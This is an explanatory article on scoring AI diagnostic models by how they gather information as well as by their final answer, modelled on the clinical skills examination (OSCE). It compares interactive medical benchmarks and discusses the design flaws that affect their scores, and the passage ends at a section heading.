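# Scoring AI diagnosis by process as well as accuracy: measures modelled on the clinical skills examination

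## Diagnosis as a process, and the examination that inspired these measures

Medical diagnosis means finding out which disease explains a patient's symptoms. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and answer in text, can do part of this work, and researchers measure how well with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Most medical benchmarks give the model a finished case, including the history and test results, and check only whether it names the right disease. In some newer tests, the model has to question a simulated patient, and its score depends partly on how it reached its answer. The idea comes from the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), a practical exam in which medical students go from room to room seeing actors who play patients, while an examiner marks what they do.

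### From a complaint to a diagnosis

Joseph Shorr is a fictional patient in a practice case for the US medical licensing examination, which *MedQA-CS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned into a test for language models. He is 46 and comes to an emergency department with chest pain that began forty minutes ago. His blood pressure is 165/85, his pulse is a regular 90 beats a minute, and he is breathing rather fast.

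Those few facts fit several conditions. The pain could come from a heart attack, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle, or from an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. It could also come from acid reflux or from the lungs. Doctors call a list of such possibilities, usually in order of likelihood, the differential diagnosis.

*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (National Academies, 2015) models the next steps as a cycle. The doctor gathers information, works out what it means for each candidate diagnosis, revises the list, and considers whether there is now enough information to act on. The doctor can interview and examine the patient, order tests and consult other clinicians, in whatever sequence suits the case. Once only one or two candidates remain, the doctor checks whether the leading one explains all the symptoms and fits the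 patient's risk factors, and whether a single disease is enough to explain the case.

Experienced doctors often skip most of this. A doctor who has seen a bull's-eye rash before recognises Lyme disease without listing alternatives. When the findings fit several diseases, doctors reason more slowly, working out what they should find if the patient had each disease and checking whether they find it. A very short consultation can therefore be the work of an expert or of someone careless, which makes it hard to score consultations by their length.

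The useful questions for Shorr's doctor to ask are those whose answers would differ between the candidate diseases. Shorr describes a pressure behind the breastbone that spreads to his left arm, neck and upper back, with nausea, sweating and breathlessness, and he has a history of high blood pressure and high cholesterol. All of this makes a heart attack more likely. But pain that reaches the back also fits an aortic dissection, and asking how bad the pain is will not settle which he has. A 2002 review of 21 studies, *Does this patient have an acute thoracic aortic dissection?*, found that 90% of dissection patients had severe pain, but severe pain is also expected in a heart attack.

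Asking how the pain began does better. In the same review 84% of dissections started suddenly, and the absence of a sudden start had a likelihood ratio of 0.3. A likelihood ratio is how common a finding is among patients who have the disease, divided by how common it is among those who do not. It plugs straight into Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

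Suppose the doctor first gives dissection a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and Shorr then says that the pain built up gradually. The new odds are 1/9 × 0.3, or about 0.033, so the probability falls to roughly 3%. (The review's confidence interval for the ratio, 0.2 to 0.5, gives a probability of 2% to 5%.) Few doctors do this sum at the bedside, but the same reasoning applies when they don't.

Shorr's "no" is a *pertinent negative*, an absent symptom or normal result that makes a rival diagnosis less likely. Most negatives are not pertinent. If Shorr has no itching between his toes, for example, that doesn't change the likelihood of any disease on the list. Even a pertinent negative usually does not rule out the rival diagnosis, and about one dissection in six, for instance, does not start suddenly.

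The doctor must also decide when to stop testing. No number of tests can make a diagnosis certain, and the National Academies committee asks only that doctors reduce uncertainty enough to choose the next step in care well. When to begin treatment depends on how sure the doctor is, how the treatment could help or harm the patient, and the drawbacks of finding out more, including delay. Tests can injure people, and false positives lead to further tests. For diseases that kill quickly without treatment, such as aortic dissection, the committee sets a very low threshold of suspicion for testing.

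*Premature closure* is the error of settling on a diagnosis before looking for the findings that could refute it. A doctor who hears "pressure", "left arm" and "sweating", then announces a heart attack without asking how the pain began, has closed prematurely. The diagnosis may still be right. In Shorr's case, the model answer lists a heart attack, or a heart short of blood, first, so a test that checks only the final diagnosis would give this doctor full marks. *Easily Missed?* advises clinicians to consider acute aortic syndrome, the group of emergencies that includes dissection, in every patient with unexplained chest pain.

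There is decent evidence that premature closure matters. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) analysed 100 diagnostic errors, of which 90 injured the patient and 33 ended in death. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and lack of knowledge was an uncommon one. The cases came from autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports, so the study covers only errors that somebody noticed and cannot be used to estimate how often doctors close early without anyone noticing an error.

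Definitions of premature closure differ, and the difference affects how it can be measured. That study defines it as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives, which happens in the doctor's head and has to be inferred. *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning*, a 2022 article, defines it as ending the process before all the information is in or verified, which a transcript can show directly.

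### The OSCE

Until the 1970s, medical schools mostly tested clinical skill by having two examiners watch or question a student over a few real patients. Results depended partly on luck, because some patients were harder than others and some examiners were stricter. Ronald Harden and colleagues introduced the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) in Scotland in 1975 to reduce the role of luck. Khan, Ramachandran and colleagues (2013) recount in *The Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* that it was an alternative to the older long-case and short-case examinations and has since spread through undergraduate and postgraduate training.

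Harden's students rotated through 16 stations in a hospital ward, spending five minutes at each. The stations came in pairs. At the first, a student carried out a task, such as taking a history from a breathless patient. At the second, the student answered questions about the findings and could not go back. Harden's team worried that students who saw the questions while still with the patient would learn from them what to look for. A language model given a finished case gets the same kind of help, because somebody has already decided which facts were worth collecting.

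Present-day OSCEs keep the format. Candidates for PLAB 2, a test run by the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, face 16 scenarios of eight minutes each, according to the GMC's *What is the PLAB 2 exam?*, and the whole thing takes about three hours. The GMC's *A sample OSCE station* gives a flavour of what happens in those eight minutes. James Horton, 45, telephones about a pain in his head, and the candidate knows nothing else. To pass, the candidate should:

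- take a history of the pain (where, how long, what sets it off, what comes with it);
- ask about medication and injuries;
- ask about relevant habits such as alcohol and sleep;
- find out what worries Horton, and show empathy;
- arrive at possible migraine;
- recommend suitable management;
- run the conversation fluently and professionally.

The diagnosis is one item of seven.

Horton is a role player with a briefing, known in medical education as a standardised patient. Standardised patients are actors, or real patients with training, who present the same case in the same way to every candidate. They standardise their behaviour as well as the facts, so the same question always gets the same reply. Khan, Gaunt and colleagues (2013), in *The Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)*, the second part of the same guide, cite an estimate of up to 15 hours to train one simulated patient.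 In the University of Edinburgh's *OSCE Station Instructions* (2024), a single station also needs a mark sheet, an equipment list, and separate instructions for the examiner, the patient and the candidate. Anyone who builds a simulated patient in software ends up writing close equivalents of most of these documents.

Examiners mark in two main ways. With a *checklist*, the examiner records whether the candidate did each thing on a list that the station's designers wrote beforehand. The guide's example, an examination of an asthmatic patient's chest, has ten yes-or-no items, from introducing oneself to tapping the chest and listening to it. A finer version has a scale for each item, so a clumsy attempt gets fewer marks than a good one. With a *global rating*, the examiner makes one overall judgement of the performance.

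Khan and colleagues illustrate the case for global ratings with an expert who ignores the prescribed sequence but does the job fluently and well. On a yes-or-no checklist, this expert can score lower than a plodding student who ticks every box. Khan and colleagues also report that examiners increasingly prefer global ratings, though how far either kind of mark reflects real clinical ability is a separate research question. Designers of AI tests also have to choose between the two, and checklists are much easier to automate.

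| Feature of the OSCE | In AI evaluations | What that looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted patient | Borrowed | A program, often another language model, answers from a case file |
| Fixed cases | Borrowed | Every model meets the same set of patients |
| Several scored dimensions | Borrowed | Separate marks for, say, history-taking, choice of tests and diagnosis |
| Human examiner | Usually dropped | Automatic counts, or a language model that grades against written criteria |
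| Hands-on examination | Dropped | The model names an examination and reads the result |
| Bedside manner | Usually dropped | No marks for rapport or empathy |

The bottom half of that table covers a large part of the human examination. Of the three areas in the GMC's *How will you be tested?*, one consists entirely of interpersonal skills, and another includes physical examination and practical procedures. A model that requests a chest examination is told in writing about a murmur that a student with a stethoscope might miss. An "OSCE-style" score for a model therefore covers the questioning and reasoning parts of the examination and very little of the rest.

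### From exam questions to simulated patients

MedQA, for years a standard benchmark in this field, includes multiple-choice questions from the written parts of the US licensing examination, each describing a patient. Models quickly got good at these questions. Yao and colleagues cite a top score of 91.1% from 2024, well above the average human candidate's. They place such questions on the lower levels of Miller's pyramid, a scheme from 1990 that ranks evidence of competence from "knows" through "knows how" to "shows how". An OSCE is meant to test the "shows how" level.

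Their own benchmark, MedQA-CS, was an early attempt to test language models at that level. They first posted it in October 2024 and published it at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. They turned 44 practice cases for Step 2 CS, the now discontinued practical part of the US examination, into 1,667 tasks. One language model plays the medical student, and another plays the examiner, marking the student's work against criteria the team adapted from the human examination. The consultation has four parts, and the last column of the table shows how closely the marks of GPT-4, the model they chose as examiner, correlated with those of human experts (1 would be perfect).

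| Part | What the student model writes | What earns marks | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The next question for the patient | A match with the case's question bank, and no repeats | 0.90 |
| Physical examination | Which examinations to do, and why | Coverage and sound reasons, with a penalty for extras | 0.92 |
| Closure | A summary for the patient, a plan, and replies to hard questions such as "Am I going to die?" | Content, plain language, compassion | 0.47 |
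| Differential diagnosis | Possible diagnoses with supporting findings | Correct names and relevant evidence | 0.78 |

MedQA-CS is thus an exception to the rule about bedside manner. Closure is also where the machine examiner did worst, which the experts attributed to the more subjective criteria in that part. The experts' own marks for closure correlated with each other at 0.86 to 0.89, so it can be marked consistently, but GPT-4 did it poorly. The choice of examiner mattered a great deal, as GPT-3.5's marks had almost no relation to the experts', or a slightly negative one, on three of the four parts. The experts checked GPT-4's marking on answers that GPT-4 itself had written, so its good correlations with their marks are weaker evidence of how well it marks other models.

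In the student role, the commercial models averaged between 48 (GPT-3.5) and 62 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) out of 100. These models date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind current ones, so the figures are of historical interest. Yao and colleagues compare them with scores above 90 on MedQA and conclude that knowledge is not the same as clinical skill. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the two tests are scored differently. A MedQA score is the percentage of correct answers, while a MedQA-CS score averages question matches and rubric points. MedQA-CS also penalises needless examinations, which pushed part of the score below zero for two small models. Before calling 62 poor, one would want to know what a competent human student scores under the same rules.

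Two gaps in the design matter more. A student model gets its information-gathering marks by matching a list, so a sensible question that isn't on the list gets none, and a question that separates two diseases counts the same as one that belongs in any patient history. The examiner model also did not mark the student model's reasoning. The team could not get stable marks for reasoning without a reference version to compare it with, so they had two medical experts read a sample of 25 instead.

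The interactive tests of 2025 and 2026 address both gaps. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ClinDEF*, have a model interact with a simulated patient and score its efficiency and reasoning as well as its answer. Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, present ROUNDS-Bench, in which the model begins with basic demographics and the main complaint, and a simulator releases each further finding only in reply to a suitable request. They also run every case a second time with all the information provided at the start, to measure directly how much worse the model does when it has to ask. Of the 468 patients in ROUNDS-Bench, 224 come from older benchmarks, MedQA and a similar collection of Indian examination questions, split up so that the model has to ask for information the original question provided.

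## What a score for the final diagnosis leaves out

A model that names the wrong disease may have failed to collect a vital fact, or it may have had the facts and misread them. A score for the final diagnosis lumps the two failures together. To pull them apart, researchers run every case twice, once in full and once by asking, as Zhan and colleagues did in ROUNDS-Bench. The patient and the model stay the same, so the researchers put the difference in accuracy down to the work of gathering information:

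$$\text{drop} = \text{accuracy with the full case} - \text{accuracy by asking}$$

Suppose a model diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly when given the full case, but only 50 when it has to question the patients itself. Lack of medical knowledge can't explain the drop of 30 percentage points, because the model recognised those diseases when it had the full case. Unusually hard cases can't explain it either, because both scores come from the same patients. Someone who saw only the 80% score would overestimate how well the model interviews patients.

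The argument works only if nothing else changes between the two runs. In practice something usually does.

### From CRAFT-MD to VivaBench

Johri, Jeong and colleagues introduced a test called CRAFT-MD in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They took 2,000 short written cases, 1,800 of them from MedQA, and had one language model play the patient while another played the doctor. The strongest doctor was a November 2023 version of GPT-4. Given the written case and four possible diagnoses, it picked the right one 82.0% of the time. When it had to interview the patient before seeing the four options, its accuracy was 62.7%. Without any options, its accuracy was 48.6% from the written case and 26.4% from the interview. GPT-3.5 and two small open models also lost accuracy. Compared with the 82.0% result, removing the answer options lowered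 GPT-4's accuracy by 33 points, while replacing the written case with an interview lowered it by 19.

Johri and colleagues also tested whether models collect the right facts in conversation but lose track of them because they are scattered over a dozen replies. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the patient's answers as one paragraph in the style of a textbook case, then had the doctor models diagnose from that. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 62.7% to 66.9% with answer options. Without them it rose from 26.4% to 27.2%, which could be chance. Scattering therefore explains about a fifth of GPT-4's drop in accuracy in the multiple-choice version and almost none of the drop in the open one. Most of the rest must come from facts that never came up in the interview.

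The doctor model could not fairly be expected to find all of those facts, though. Some of the written cases contained examination findings and laboratory results, but the researchers had instructed the model to cover symptoms, past illness, medication and family history, and had not told it that it could examine the patient.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Diagnostic Performance on JAMA Clinical Challenges* (2025) describes a test without this flaw. It uses 815 cases from a medical journal's quiz series, with one agent playing the patient and another providing examination findings, laboratory results and images on request. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions still fell, from 79.8% to 69.1% for OpenAI's o1 and from 74.5% to 51.3% for GPT-4o.

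In ROUNDS-Bench, Zhan and colleagues tested 15 models, mostly from 2024 and the first half of 2025, on all 468 cases. Every model scored lower when it had to ask for information, by an average of 12.75 points, counting only exact diagnoses. In many of the lost cases, the diagnosis went from exactly right to wrong. Ideally, a model short of information would instead give a less specific diagnosis in the right family.

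*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) reports much larger drops on VivaBench, a benchmark modelled on the oral examination that some medical students take. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of six models from early 2025, put the right diagnosis first in 69% of cases when given full information and in 35% when it had to ask for that information. Grok 3 Mini fell from 60% to 16%. These figures come from a single run of each model.

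Gemini 2.5 Pro was also tested on ROUNDS-Bench, where its score fell 15.8 points (from 65.2% to 49.4%), less than half of its drop on VivaBench. Differences between the tests could explain this. In ROUNDS-Bench, a single request can release the whole history of the patient's present illness, while VivaBench matches each question to individual findings. About half of the ROUNDS-Bench cases began as exam questions, while the VivaBench cases come from published case reports. The size of the drop therefore depends on the test as well as the model, so comparing drops from different benchmarks makes little sense.

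### Hx2Dx Arena

Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) took particular care to keep the two runs alike in *Hx2Dx*, named after doctors' shorthand for history (Hx) and diagnosis (Dx). Their Hx2Dx Arena, from November 2026, contains 1,000 patients from case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), all well enough to talk. They split each report into the final diagnosis, a script of what the patient could plausibly say, and a register of every examination and test with its result, including the original images.

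When a model diagnoses by asking, it starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It can then question the patient or request examinations and tests for up to 50 turns before giving its diagnosis. When the same model diagnoses from the full case, it gets that sentence, the script and the whole register in a single prompt. In principle, it could have obtained all of this information by asking. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which is also one of the seven models being tested, plays the patient and grades the diagnosis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The accuracy figures count partially correct diagnoses as successes.

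| Model | Full case | By asking | Drop (points) | From GLM 5.3 Flash's interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 | (its own) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 24.8 | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 36.2 | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 34.3 | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 34.2 | 45.9% |
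| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 29.4 | 44.9% |

The top four models in the table are from the 2026 generation, and the bottom three are older. Ravenda and colleagues leave larger reasoning models to future work.

Every model scored lower when it had to ask questions than when it was given the full case, and GPT-6 Luna, a version of OpenAI's GPT-6, lost the most points. It ranked first with the full case but third when it had to ask, behind GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This change in ranking matters more than the size of the drop. If every model's score had fallen by about the same amount, a hospital could still choose a model by its full-case score and expect less of it. With these results, the hospital would choose a model that was worse at interviewing than two it had turned down.

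Having to ask questions lowered GPT-6 Luna's accuracy by the most points, but Luna started from a higher accuracy and kept over half of it. Ministral 8B lost the largest share of its accuracy, 61%.

Ravenda and colleagues also broke down accuracy by specialty. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy by asking was lowest in lung medicine (26.9%, from 55 cases) and highest in obstetrics and gynaecology (58.0%, from only 17). They suggest that a lung diagnosis often depends on scans, breathing tests or something the patient inhaled at work, none of which is an obvious thing to ask about when a patient has a cough. That is plausible, but their breakdown covers only the interviews. Without the full-case scores for each specialty, one can't tell whether lung cases are hard to investigate or would be hard to diagnose even with all the information.

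### Diagnosing from another model's interview

A drop of 36.5 points could still mean either that the model never obtained the decisive facts or that it obtained them but failed to put them together as they came in one at a time. To find out which, Ravenda and colleagues took the interviews by GLM 5.3 Flash, the model best at asking questions, and removed the final diagnosis from each. They then gave the interviews to the other models as though those models had asked the questions themselves, and told them to make a diagnosis.

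Giving all the models the same findings in the same order separates gathering from inference. If one model then diagnoses better than another, it must be better at inference. And if a model does better with GLM's interviews than with its own, GLM must have collected more useful findings.

Llama 4 Scout scored 23.6% with its own interviews and 48.0% with GLM's. Ministral 8B also more than doubled its score, and Gemma 3 27B nearly did. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 32.5 points to 11.4, so the weak models' low scores were mainly due to poor interviewing.

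The result also lets one divide each model's drop in two:

$$\text{full} - \text{own} = (\text{GLM's} - \text{own}) + (\text{full} - \text{GLM's})$$

Here "own" is the model's accuracy from its own interviews, and "GLM's" is its accuracy from GLM's interviews. GLM's questions recovered 24.4 of the 34.3 points for Llama 4 Scout, leaving 9.9 unrecovered. For GPT-6 Luna, they recovered 8.9 of the 36.5 points, leaving 27.6.

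Ravenda and colleagues conclude that models perform poorly when they have to ask for evidence mostly because they fail to obtain it. The experiment supports this well for the three weakest models, which recovered between 65% and 71% of their drop. It accounts for only about a quarter of GPT-6 Luna's drop. The rest may well be due to evidence that GLM also failed to collect, but the experiment can't show that.

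Even the recovered part may be partly due to GLM's reasoning. The interviews included GLM's written readings of X-rays and other images, so a model that reads images badly got help with inference as well as with facts. The doctor's questions also reveal what the doctor suspects. If the doctor asks whether the patient keeps parrots, a reader can guess which infection the doctor has in mind, whatever the patient replies. A cleaner version would remove GLM's questions and comments and keep only the findings, much as Johri and colleagues did when they turned interviews into paragraphs.

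### Choosing the facts afterwards

Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, separated the two skills without a second interviewer. The main experiment used DeepSeek V3.2 and 181 cases that the model had already diagnosed correctly from the full text. In one condition, the model requested facts one at a time. In the other, it read the whole case without the diagnosis and ranked the facts by usefulness, and a fresh copy of the model then diagnosed from the top of that list. The model was right in 33.1% of cases after three requests, while the fresh copy was right in 73.5% when given the three top-ranked facts.

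Wasted requests explain some of this. A quarter of the requests repeated information the model already had, and another 16% matched nothing in the case, so three requests produced only about two new facts. When Ling cut the list of picked facts to the same number, accuracy with them was still 63.0%. Letting the model choose its requests from a menu instead of writing them freely did not help. The model was mostly requesting the wrong information. Ling confirmed this by taking interviews in which the model had the diagnosis wrong and adding the fact the model had ranked first in hindsight. This corrected the diagnosis more often than adding a control fact from the same case, by 38.8 percentage points.

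Ling acknowledges that the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage in one respect, because somebody who picks tests after reading all the results knows which came back abnormal. No doctor knows that when ordering tests, so even a perfect questioner would probably choose less well.

Better questioning recovers part of the loss. On a separate set of 200 cases, Ling found that an improved method of choosing questions raised accuracy by 14.5 points. *MeDxAgent* (2026) presents a system of cooperating agents that recovers 52.3% of the gap between a baseline agent and one with full information. Some of that gain may come from better reasoning rather than better questions.

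### What the full case gives away

In Ling's experiment, a single fact, picked afterwards, was enough for the right diagnosis in 55.8% of cases. Some facts in a full case are evidently almost enough for a diagnosis on their own. In an NEJM report, the obvious candidate is a biopsy result. If a patient has a shadow on the lung and the register contains a pathologist's description of the tissue, a model given the full case only has to read that description, but a model that has to ask for information gets it only if it requests a biopsy. A doctor would request one only after suspecting something that a biopsy could confirm.

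Ravenda and colleagues acknowledge that the full case includes investigations that may point to the diagnosis by themselves. This makes it less clear that the models "reason well once the relevant data are available", because repeating what a pathologist has written takes little reasoning. Their other conclusion, that the models failed to obtain evidence they could have asked for, still holds.

Case reports can also give the answer away more subtly. Doctors usually write them after they know the diagnosis, and may choose their details and words accordingly. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, tried to measure this with hospital records of 1,053 emergency patients. They gave four language models different descriptions of the same patient and had them choose among 50 groups of diagnoses:

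- From the facts on record at arrival, such as the complaint, vital signs and past illnesses, the models were right 25.4% of the time.
- From summaries of the kind that benchmarks use, they were right 39.7% of the time.
- From the history in the discharge notes, they were right 45.3% of the time.

Deleting the names of diseases from every version left the gaps unchanged, so a benchmark designer can't solve the problem by finding and removing the answer. However, the database holds no bedside notes from the patient's arrival, so some of the extra details may be things the patient really did say on the first day. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. Their models were also fairly small. When they tested six interactive agents, texts written with hindsight raised the scores but barely changed the ranking.

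In Hx2Dx Arena, hindsight probably raises both the full-case score and the interview score, since the patient's script comes from the same report as the rest of the case. But a model given the full case sees every telling detail at once, while one that interviews the patient learns only some of them, so hindsight may widen the gap between the two scores.

Memorisation could also widen the gap, because a model is much more likely to recognise a published case from its full text than from one sentence about a middle-aged man with a cough. Chiu and colleagues suspect that the published cases they used were in the models' training data, and Ravenda and colleagues raise the same possibility for the NEJM reports they used, the oldest of which dates from 1992.

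Giving credit for partly correct answers raises some models' scores more than others'. If only exact diagnoses count, GLM 5.3 Flash's accuracy in interviews falls from 54.4% to 36.6%, and Llama 4 Scout's from 23.6% to 7.7%. The order of the four strongest models stays the same. Ravenda and colleagues report these strict results only for interviews, so their table doesn't show how much accuracy drops from the full case to the interview under the stricter rule. That drop might well be larger, because the details that make a diagnosis exact, such as the subtype of a tumour, usually come from late tests that the full case includes. Zhan and colleagues found a drop while counting only exact answers, so lenient grading did not create the effect.

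A model that runs out of turns has to guess, so some of its lost score is due to the turn limit. GPT-6 Luna used nearly all of its 50 turns, so the limit may have lowered its score in particular. ROUNDS-Bench has a much tighter limit of ten turns, with one request in each.

### Stronger models

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested more powerful models than the other studies did. It has 333 cases written by clinicians, each with a simulated patient and clinical tools for tasks such as ordering blood tests. By asking questions, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly, and GPT-6 Astra 87.4%. These scores are far above the best in Hx2Dx Arena, but much of the difference could come from the cases, because NEJM reports tend to feature complex or uncommon presentations.

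Fang and colleagues also raised or removed the default limit of 32 steps for five models on 50 of the tasks, while keeping the limit of ten turns with the patient. Diagnostic accuracy changed by at most eight points, rising for some models and falling for others. So the step limit did not reduce accuracy much in this test.

For five models, the researchers compare accuracy when the model conducts the encounter with accuracy when it receives the patient's intake record in a single prompt. The record contains the complaint, history, medication, allergies and family history. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 34.5 points lower when it conducted the encounter, and DeepSeek V4 Flash 46.2 points lower, but GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher and two smaller OpenAI models also improved. Those models probably improved because they could order tests during the encounter, whereas the intake record contained no new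 test results. The two versions are therefore not a clean pair, and the result depends heavily on what the researchers include in the full case. All models lose accuracy by conducting the encounter when the full case includes every scan and biopsy, but some gain when it leaves out the tests.

The DeepSeek result is evidence against treating a drop in accuracy as a measure of poor questioning. DeepSeek V4 Pro raised 87.8% of the topics that the clinicians had marked as essential, almost the same share as GPT-6 Astra (88.0%), but it diagnosed only 29.4% of cases correctly, against 63.9% from the intake record. Poor history-taking can hardly be the cause. The model may have struggled with the software, since it completed the required tool calls in only 13.8% of cases, and in KlinikeBench a model has to type commands into a terminal to do anything, including recording its diagnosis. In Hx2Dx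 Arena, which has no such terminal, its successor V4.1 Flash had the smallest drop of any model.

### The case for scoring only the answer

Someone could accept all this and still want to score only the diagnosis, as long as the model has to ask for its information, because patients need the right answer. A patient with an aortic dissection gains nothing from a thorough, well-reasoned interview that ends in a diagnosis of acid reflux.

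The diagnosis is also the easiest thing to grade. Two examiners may disagree about whether a question was useful, but checking whether a model wrote "aortic dissection" or an equivalent is fairly routine. Partly correct answers still leave room for disagreement. In CRAFT-MD, the automatic grader agreed with medical experts 93% of the time.

When a model has to ask for the facts of a case, its diagnostic accuracy already depends partly on its questions, because a model that misses the decisive facts will often get the diagnosis wrong. A hospital choosing between two models can reasonably run both through an interactive test and take the one with more correct diagnoses. A developer who wants to know what to fix needs more than that score, because it doesn't show whether the model asked poor questions or reasoned badly.

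Accuracy by asking also fails to detect a careless interview that ends in the right diagnosis, like that of the doctor who diagnoses Joseph Shorr's heart attack without asking how the pain began. KlinikeBench gives a rough idea of how common this is. Besides the diagnosis, it checks whether the model raised every essential topic, made every required tool call and kept to the limits on its actions. Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly but passed all the checks in only 29.4%, the highest pass rate among 31 models.

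That result is less damning than it looks, because the rule is all or nothing. The median case has four essential topics and five required tool calls. A model that got each of the nine right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would complete the set in 39% of cases (0.9⁹). Claude Opus 5 raised 89.9% of the essential topics. It failed mostly on tool calls, completing the full set in 44.1% of cases. The tools include prescriptions, referrals and follow-up plans, which matter to a patient but don't help identify the disease. An all-or-nothing score treats a doctor who forgets to book a follow-up the same as one who never considers a dissection, though these are different kinds of mistake.

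## How a simulated consultation is built

Process scores are based on the transcript of a consultation. The model being tested writes only part of that transcript, and software simulating the patient and the laboratory writes the rest. If that software reveals too much unprompted, generates a false test result or omits a real one, the model's score changes even though its ability has not.

### ClinDEF step by step

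ClinDEF creates its own patients. It starts from a knowledge graph, which is a database linking diseases to their symptoms. The software draws a disease from the graph and looks up the matching passage in a medical encyclopedia. A language model reads the passage and writes a patient who has the disease, with an age, a job, past illnesses, symptoms, examination findings and test results. Its instructions forbid it to mention the diagnosis or any treatment. Tang and colleagues define the finished case file as

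$$C = (d, T_d, P_{\text{info}}, S_d)$$

where $d$ is the disease, $T_d$ the encyclopedia passage, $P_{\text{info}}$ the patient's personal details and $S_d$ the symptoms. They generated 1,500 patients in this way, in five sets of 300.

Two programs, both running on GPT-5, then answer the model being tested. The patient agent replies to questions about symptoms and history, and the examiner agent reports the results of physical examinations and tests. At each turn the tested model writes out its reasoning and takes one action (ask, test or diagnose). A diagnosis ends the consultation. If the model reaches the 15-turn limit without one, it fails the case.

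Suppose the software draws pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung, and the language model invents a patient called Maria Lund, a 41-year-old office worker. She first says that she has been out of breath since yesterday. The tested model asks whether this came on suddenly, and she says it did, while she was making coffee. It asks about chest pain, and she describes a stabbing pain on the right side whenever she breathes in. It asks about her legs, and she mentions a sore left calf. The tested model orders a D-dimer, a blood test that detects fragments of dissolving clot. The examiner agent reports the level only as "elevated", because its instructions rule out exact values. The tested model then orders a CT scan of the lung arteries, reads that one of them is blocked, and diagnoses a pulmonary embolism on its sixth turn.

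When a question goes beyond the information the agents were given, they make up an answer. The patient agent's instructions tell it to "improvise", and the examiner agent has to write a plausible report using its own medical knowledge. Tests unrelated to the disease come back normal. Each reply also carries a tag, which ClinDEF later uses to count findings.

Improvised answers may not stay consistent. Tang and colleagues say the agents use the dialogue so far, but the patient prompt they print has slots only for a disease description and the doctor's latest question. Unless the software supplies the earlier conversation in some other way, Lund could deny taking any medicines at turn 3 and mention the contraceptive pill at turn 9. Two models that word the same question differently might also get different answers, and then they would not be tested on the same patient. Human OSCEs use scripts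 to prevent this.

### Other ways to answer a request

ROUNDS-Bench, VivaBench and Hx2Dx Arena all start from existing cases, and their designers tried harder to stop the software from inventing information. The table shows what each benchmark does when a model asks for information that isn't in the case file.

| Benchmark | Information in the file | A symptom not in the file | A test not in the file |
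|---|---|---|---|
| ClinDEF | A new reply, written to fit the disease | An improvised answer | A plausible invented result, or "normal" if the test is unrelated to the disease |
| ROUNDS-Bench | The stored text, word for word | A denial | "This test was not performed yet" |
| VivaBench | The matching coded findings, turned into sentences | A denial | A normal result for common tests, "not available" for uncommon ones |
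| Hx2Dx Arena | An answer from the patient's script, or the original result | An answer that keeps to the script | A notice that the test is unavailable |

To build ROUNDS-Bench, Zhan and colleagues had a language model sort each case into six sections, from personal details to test results. A separate check rejected records containing anything that was not in the original. The patient program copies the stored text word for word, so a model that asks for a finding reads the same words as a model given the full case. The program also ignores catch-all requests such as "Tell me everything".

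That rule is weaker than it sounds, because a single request can release a whole section. A model can get everything except the test results with three requests, for the present illness, the past history and the physical examination. ROUNDS-Bench therefore mostly tests which investigations a model orders, and a model can do well on it without being able to question a patient well.

Removing the diagnosis can also leave gaps in the stored text. In Zhan and colleagues' sample case, a man has chills, aching joints and signs of an inflamed heart. The entry for his heart biopsy records that doctors took eight specimens but not what the specimens showed, so a model that orders the biopsy gets no result.

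VivaBench requires specific questions. Chiu and colleagues split each case into separate findings and labelled them, where possible, with codes from standard medical vocabularies. When the model being tested asks a question, GPT-4.1 identifies the findings it refers to, and the software returns them. The researchers compared this matching with human annotations on 100 cases. For questions about the patient's history, GPT-4.1 found 94% to 99% of the findings it should have, depending on which model was asking. Between 82% and 89% of the findings it picked were correct, so the model being tested regularly receives findings it did not ask for.

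Missed matches do more harm, because VivaBench treats a symptom it cannot match as absent. If the matching misses Lund's sore calf, she denies having one. The matching was weaker for laboratory tests, where it missed 17% of the results that Gemini 2.5 Pro should have received, some of which could have come back as normal. The true error rates may be higher, because Chiu and colleagues apparently used the same 100 annotated cases to improve the matching prompt and to measure its errors.

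In Hx2Dx Arena, the program that handles tests searches the register of documented results and never makes up new ones. Every abnormal scan or blood test that a model is given therefore comes from the real patient.

### What the reply rules do to the scores

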